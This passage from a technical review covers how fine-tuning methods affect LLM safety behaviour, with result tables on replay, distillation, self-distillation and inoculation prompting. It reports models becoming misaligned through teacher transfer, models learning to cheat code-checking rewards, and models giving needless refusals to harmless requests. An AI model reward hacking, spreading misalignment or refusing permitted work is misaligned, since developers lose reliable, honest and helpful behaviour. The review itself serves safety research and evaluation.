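| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Each figure has a margin of error of one to two points, so outside mathematics the objectives are practically indistinguishable. In mathematics, SFT with a KL penalty did worst, although it looked better than plain SFT on the one jailbreak. Including short runs in the averages could hide a difference that appears only later in training, but it can't explain why the order changes.

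ORPO's advantage in mathematics also came with less learning. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of GSM8K problems. The model trained with inoculation prompting had almost the same attack success rate (9.3%) and solved 73.5%.

The written loss functions raise further doubts about what the experiment compares. The DPO loss is

−log σ( β · ( log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) ) ),

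which has no reference model. If the training code matches this formula, the method is closer to SimPO without its length correction, and its poor result doesn't count against standard DPO. The KL-penalized loss subtracts the penalty, so that moving away from the starting model would lower the loss. This is presumably a misprint. Even with the correct sign, a weight of 0.001 is so small that the penalty should have little effect, judging by the earlier experiment in which weak penalties on SFT left forgetting almost unchanged.

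The training data also differed slightly. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, which gave DPO and ORPO information about safety that SFT never received. This could explain some of ORPO's advantage, but it can't be enough on its own, because DPO used such pairs too and did little better than SFT. ORPO's SFT term may have helped by keeping the preferred answers probable.

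Narrow training also changed behavior unrelated to jailbreaks. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. Most models stayed fairly stable on tests of truthfulness, toxic text and gender bias.

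### When the training signal is bad

In the experiments on drift, the training data and rewards didn't favor harmful behavior. When they do, training on a model's own fresh answers protects its safety behavior much less.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how bad behavior passes from one model to another. They made misaligned teachers by training a well-behaved model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers also misbehaved in other areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The students began as copies of the original model and trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways. With SFT, they imitated the teacher's answers. In *off-policy distillation*, they matched all the teacher's next-token probabilities on those answers. In *on-policy distillation*, they wrote their own answers,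 and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token they chose.

Askin and colleagues filtered out visibly misaligned answers before training on the teacher's text. The table shows the percentage of coherent but misaligned answers from students based on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model gave 6.7% such answers and the teachers 83.3%:

| Training | Prompts on many topics | Mathematics prompts |
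|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

With varied prompts, both on-policy and off-policy distillation passed on more of the teacher's misalignment than SFT did, probably because the teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single chosen token. In on-policy distillation, the students wrote all the answers they trained on, but this reduced the transfer by only about four points compared with off-policy distillation.

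Askin and colleagues tested whether the teacher had simply reinforced occasional bad answers from the student. They removed misaligned student answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the data. After three passes, the students were as misaligned as those trained without the filter. The teacher had evidently influenced them through the wording of answers that looked harmless.

In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the student largely kept the programming ability that its teacher had lost. The results on mathematics prompts suggest why the two findings differ. Those prompts gave a misaligned teacher less opportunity to pass on its bad behavior, and on-policy distillation did no worse than SFT on them. The programming task may similarly have revealed little of what the teacher had forgotten. Still, a narrow task doesn't make a bad teacher safe, since even mathematics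 prompts left the students more than three times as misaligned as the original model.

A faulty reward can have a similar effect without any teacher. If a model can earn reward by cheating, such as by fooling the program that checks its code, RL makes cheating answers more likely. Success and good behavior are then no longer independent, so Cho and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect safety to stay the same. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed that the damage can spread beyond cheating. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes their finding as emergent misalignment in production RL, which inoculation prompting substantially reduced. According to Askin and colleagues, filtering out the episodes where the model cheated did not remove the misalignment that followed.

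Preference losses can also remove safety behavior when the pairs favor harmful answers, as Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026). (The refusals that Razin and colleagues' model lost through likelihood displacement are a different case, because those pairs preferred refusals.)

If safety falls, a developer can look for the cause by correcting only the training signal and keeping the method and prompts the same. The corrected signal can come from a well-behaved teacher or a reward that the model can't earn by cheating. This can make a large difference. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the students close to the original model's behavior. If safety still falls with a good signal, drift is the more likely cause, and fresher training answers or smaller updates may help.

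## Ways to keep safety behavior during narrow fine-tuning, and their costs

Mixing a few hundred safety examples into the training data prevents most of the loss of refusals during narrow fine-tuning. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem that tests of the new task don't reveal. Developers can instead repair the model afterwards, let the starting model write the final reply, or change the training prompts, but there is less evidence that these methods protect safety.

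### Replaying safety examples

Replay means training on examples of an old task while teaching a new one. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared it with other methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on school mathematics, film reviews or programming, using six methods besides plain SFT:

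- Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples with the safe model's logits, which are its raw scores for every possible next token. It penalizes changes to those scores.
- A-GEM also stores safety examples. When an update would make the model worse on them, it removes the conflicting part of the update.
- Refresh Learning trains on stored safety examples alongside the new data. Before each update, it takes a short unlearning step to discard unimportant information.
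- Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no examples. It penalizes changes in the activity of the model's last layer on the new task's data.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for safety training.
- MagMax combines the weights from the safety training and the new task after both are finished.

The first three columns give the attack success rate after training on each task, averaged over three tests. All figures are percentages:

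| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |

Refresh Learning had the lowest attack success rates, but its accuracy on film reviews was 87.3%, compared with 95.4% for SFT and 94.4% for DER.

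The stored safety examples equaled only 5% of the task data, or 250 examples for mathematics. They also helped when 10% of the training data was harmful. In that case, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics was 2.3% with DER and 76.7% with SFT. With only 50 safety examples, DER's rate was still just 3.5%. LwF failed when the harmful share reached 20%, with an attack success rate of 55.6%.

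With 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked risky, while the SFT model refused 1.3%. Alssum and colleagues don't compare these rates with the safe model's, so DER may just have preserved that model's tendency to refuse such requests.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two ways of using the same safety examples. They trained chat models from Mistral and Meta on Python code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. With each task's 5,000 examples they mixed 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but risky-looking requests with helpful answers. The model either imitated these replies, matched the starting model's logits on them (as in DER), or did both. The table gives average percentages over three task orders, with needless refusals on two tests of harmless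 requests:

| Model | Use of safety examples | Attack success rate | Needless refusals (XSTest) | Needless refusals (OR-Bench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Before training | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| | None | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| | Imitation | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| | Matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| | None | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
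| | Imitation | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| | Matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Matching keeps a model close to its original behavior, including its faults. It suits a model like Llama that is already fairly safe, but it leaves Mistral complying with nearly half of the harmful requests. Imitation makes both models safer than they were, but it also causes many more needless refusals. Scores on the three tasks were similar across methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the added refusals.

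The balance of harmful and harmless requests in the safety examples also matters. With equal numbers of each, Mistral's needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, but its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points. The wording of the refusals may help too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that only state a refusal with ones that only explain why the request is a problem. After 1,024 examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 24% of XSTest's harmless requests when trained on the plain refusals and 71% when trained on the explanations. It complied with 3% or less of harmful requests in both cases.

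### Whether the refusals should be the model's own

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its original safety data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a way to have the model generate a substitute. The researchers ask the model to repeat a request it refused on some topic, such as weapons or privacy, and write the start of its reply, which it completes with a request. The model then answers these invented requests. If a second model flags an answer as unsafe, the researchers tell the first model that the request is harmful, and it writes a refusal to replace the answer.

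Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five ordinary tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies on four safety tests:

| Safety examples | Unsafe replies (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 31.6 |
| Aegis, another public dataset | 3.6 |
| The model's own answers, unedited | 5.9 |
| The same, filtered and without unsafe answers | 5.0 |
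| The same, with unsafe answers replaced by the model's own refusals | 0.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the share was 3.7%. The model's unedited answers barely helped, probably because they included the mistakes it already made on difficult requests. The choice of examples may explain part of the final improvement, since up to half of the safety data in that version came from these difficult requests.

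The results don't show that refusals have to be in the model's own words. OLMo 2's original safety data, which is public, worked about as well as the generated data (0.6% and 0.5% unsafe replies, respectively). For Mistral, Aegis did slightly better than the generated data. Generating the data took only about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. But Fang and colleagues measured only unsafe replies and accuracy on the new tasks, so we don't know how many harmless requests the models refused.

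Using the model's own words may matter more for reasoning. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prompted reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, kept the replies that a safety filter accepted, and trained the models on these together with their ordinary answers to harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 64.9 to 64.4. Training on a larger model's answers to the same prompts lowered it to 60.9. However, training on 1,000 carefully selected examples from another large model left it at 65.0, so outside text doesn't always harm reasoning, and the amount and selection of text may also matter.

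It seems safest for a developer to use the model's own wording where possible but correct its judgment about which requests to refuse.

### Self-distilled safety training

A model can also learn to refuse from answers it writes during training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the prompted-copy method to safety. The student answers a harmful request and is trained to match the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy that has a safety instruction in its prompt. In one of the models tested, the two copies' probabilities differed most over the first ten tokens, where a reply usually starts to refuse or comply. SFT on saved refusals instead spreads its updates over the whole reply.

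In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that much of the self-distillation signal is unrelated to safety. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence between student and teacher, and 71% of those tokens were irrelevant to safety, such as punctuation or alternative choices of ordinary words. Similarly, students in the earlier self-distillation experiments copied a teacher's phrases and formatting.

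EOPSA keeps only the useful part of the signal:

1. The student writes an answer of at most 128 tokens at first. Longer answers give the teacher less chance to help, because it often fails to return to a safe reply after a long harmful opening.
2. At each position, the method compares the student's most likely token with the teacher's. It keeps positions where the teacher turns towards caution, as when "The" becomes "Wait" or "make" becomes "check". A language model prepares the list of such changes for each model family in advance.
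3. An update moves the student towards the teacher at those positions only.
4. The length limit rises, up to 1,024 tokens, once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of the student's partial answers at the greater length.

On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about seven tokens per answer to train on, compared with more than 650 for ordinary self-distillation. The table shows average percentages for that model and for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

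| Training | Qwen: safe replies | Qwen: needless refusals | Qwen: reasoning | DeepSeek: safe replies | DeepSeek: needless refusals | DeepSeek: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| SFT on a larger model's replies | 88.3 | 22.8 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 29.2 | 66.3 |
| SFT on saved replies of its own (ThinkSafe) | 79.5 | 2.6 | 60.3 | 70.4 | 4.2 | 64.8 |
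| GRPO | 83.7 | 13.4 | 60.0 | 85.4 | 8.2 | 65.7 |
| Fu and colleagues' self-distillation | 88.7 | 10.6 | 59.9 | 93.4 | 12.6 | 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 96.1 | 14.6 | 66.7 |

EOPSA produced the safest models and preserved reasoning well, although ordinary variation between runs could explain most of the differences in reasoning scores. Its weakness is again needless refusals, which rose from 1.4% to 14.6% in the DeepSeek model. The loss covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't directly reward answering harmless ones.

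The method requires access to the model's weights, new answers generated throughout training, and a prepared list of token changes. Liu and colleagues report that it takes half as long to generate answers as ordinary self-distillation. They tested it as safety training for reasoning models, not during or after narrow fine-tuning. A developer could use it to restore safety behavior after narrow fine-tuning, but would have to check that the model keeps its new skill.

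### Letting the starting model write the reply

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no further training in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The fine-tuned model first drafts an answer to a question. The starting model then receives the question and the draft, is told to treat the draft as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

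The tests covered 19 pairs of starting and fine-tuned models on mathematics, programming and estimating the nutrients in meals. SFT lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. With SFT-as-context, these scores were on average within 2.2 points of the starting models' scores, and most of the new skill remained. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 11.3% to 56.0% after SFT and was 53.8% with SFT-as-context.

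The nutrition models show why SFT-as-context can be useful for a narrow product. After SFT on English meal descriptions, they replied in the user's language to only 1.9% of descriptions in other languages, down from 77.3%, and they estimated nutrients for messages that weren't about food. With SFT-as-context, they replied in the right language 73.7% of the time and recognized 98.0% of the messages that weren't about food. Giving the starting model its own draft instead didn't improve its nutrient estimates for English meals, so the benefit came from the fine-tuned model's draft and not just from a second attempt.

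The developer has to run two models and generate two replies to every question, which raises cost and delay. The larger uncertainty is safety, because none of the 11 benchmarks tests it. If the fine-tuned model complies with a harmful request, the starting model sees a harmful draft and an instruction to treat it as helpful. The starting model might still refuse, or the draft might act like a jailbreak. Having the starting model screen each request before it sees the draft could reduce this risk, but that would also need testing.

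### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts and leaves the answers alone. Suppose some programming answers in a dataset are written to pass the tests without solving the problem. SFT on these answers would teach the model to cheat on any programming problem. The developer therefore adds "cheat on the tests" or a similar instruction to the training prompts, and leaves it out when people use the model.

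The instruction makes cheating more likely before training starts, so the model has less to learn. If it raises the probability of a cheating token from 1% to 80%, the SFT push on that token's score shrinks from 0.99 to 0.20. The behavior the model still learns may also depend on the instruction being present.

Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default. Their inoculated Llama model had 73.5% accuracy in school mathematics and an attack success rate of 9.3%. However, their averages over all lengths of training don't support the recommendation, because the attack success rate in mathematics was 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 8.5% with SFT. The mathematics answers were presumably correct, so there was little bad behavior for the prompts to account for. On legal and cybersecurity questions, the attack success rate was slightly lower with inoculation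 prompting than with SFT, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The method's effect on reasoning is just as uneven. In the Alpaca experiments, researchers put examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts to make the students less likely to adopt the teacher's style permanently. This partly protected the mathematical ability of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.1, but was less effective for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A control version without the teacher's answers never helped.

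The two 2025 papers that introduced inoculation prompting, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe further limits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found signs that the method works less well in longer training. It also made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when asked. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that calling the assistant "malicious" in the training prompt nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, while calling it "evil" worked much less well.

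Unwanted behavior can also return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word as the cue, found that misbehavior often returned even when the prompt negated the cue. Inoculation takes very little effort to try, but the developer must know which behavior to name and must test prompts similar to the training prompts.

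### A customer-service model

Suppose a retailer has 5,000 customer-service answers from a large outside model and wants to use them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. SFT on those answers is the simplest choice but the riskiest, because it trains the model on another model's style, on one kind of conversation, and on examples with almost no refusals.

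The evidence favors using the outside model's answers as hints in Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' self-distillation, which taught new tasks better than SFT and caused much less forgetting. The retailer should first check that the copy prompted with these hints gives good answers, because small models can be poor at using hints. It should also test the outside model for bad behavior, which can pass to a model trained on its answers, even when those answers look harmless.

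GRPO would be a strong candidate for the training loss if a program could check the answers, but no program can reliably tell whether a reply has settled a complaint. A language model could score the replies instead, though the customer-service model might then learn to write replies that score well without helping the customer. Self-distillation avoids this problem but takes longer than SFT. If it is too slow, the retailer could use Iterative-SFT, with people or a language model selecting good answers in each round. A KL penalty computed only on the customer-service prompts would be a weak safeguard for safety behavior.

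**Safety examples.** Since the starting model is fairly safe, the retailer could add about 250 to 500 safety examples and train the new model to match the starting model's logits on them. Half could be harmless requests that sound risky, such as a customer's question about what will kill wasps in a shed. If tests reveal requests that the starting model answers but should refuse, the retailer can add refusals to them in the model's own words.

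If the retailer has already run SFT and the model's reasoning has suffered, a little more training on the starting model's replies may restore it. SFT-as-context is another option if the retailer can afford to run both models. Inoculation prompting fits less well because the retailer probably wants to keep some of the outside model's tone.

No experiment has tested this whole procedure. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues didn't measure refusals. Alssum and colleagues, like Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, combined replay with SFT rather than self-distillation. The evidence also doesn't show how much of another model's manner a model can adopt before its refusals weaken, or whether it stays safe throughout a long conversation with an angry customer.

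### What to test before and after

The retailer should run the same tests on the starting model and the fine-tuned one:

- **Refusals.** Send openly harmful requests, and measure both how often the model refuses and how often its replies are harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a small Llama model's replies became less harmful during fine-tuning even as it complied with more requests.
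- **Disguised harmful requests.** Include role-play, translation and other jailbreaks. After inoculation prompting, also include prompts that resemble the training prompts.
- **Needless refusals.** Use harmless requests that sound dangerous, both general ones and ones that real customers might send.
- **Long reasoning.** Use problems that need many steps, because multiple-choice tests with short answers can miss the damage. For a reasoning model, read some of the reasoning before harmful replies as well.
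- **Other languages.** Check whether the model still answers correctly, replies in the customer's language and refuses harmful requests in that language.

Safety tests need enough prompts to detect a small change. With 240 harmful requests, a measured attack success rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Developers should also repeat the tests after every stage of training. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama's attack success rate was 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when science came last.

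KL on the customer-service data can't replace these tests, because it averages over prompts that are almost all harmless. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the model's refusal rate on such prompts falls from 99% to 1%. If nothing else about its answers changes, KL(start‖trained) is 4.5 nats on the harmful prompts but only 0.0045 on average. If the data contains no harmful prompts, the loss of refusals adds nothing to the average.

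Measurements inside the model aren't a safe substitute either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in each model's internal activity linked to refusing. In Mistral, matching logits preserved this direction almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.98) but left an attack success rate of 46.7%. Imitating refusals changed the direction much more (0.72) but lowered the attack success rate to 1.0%.
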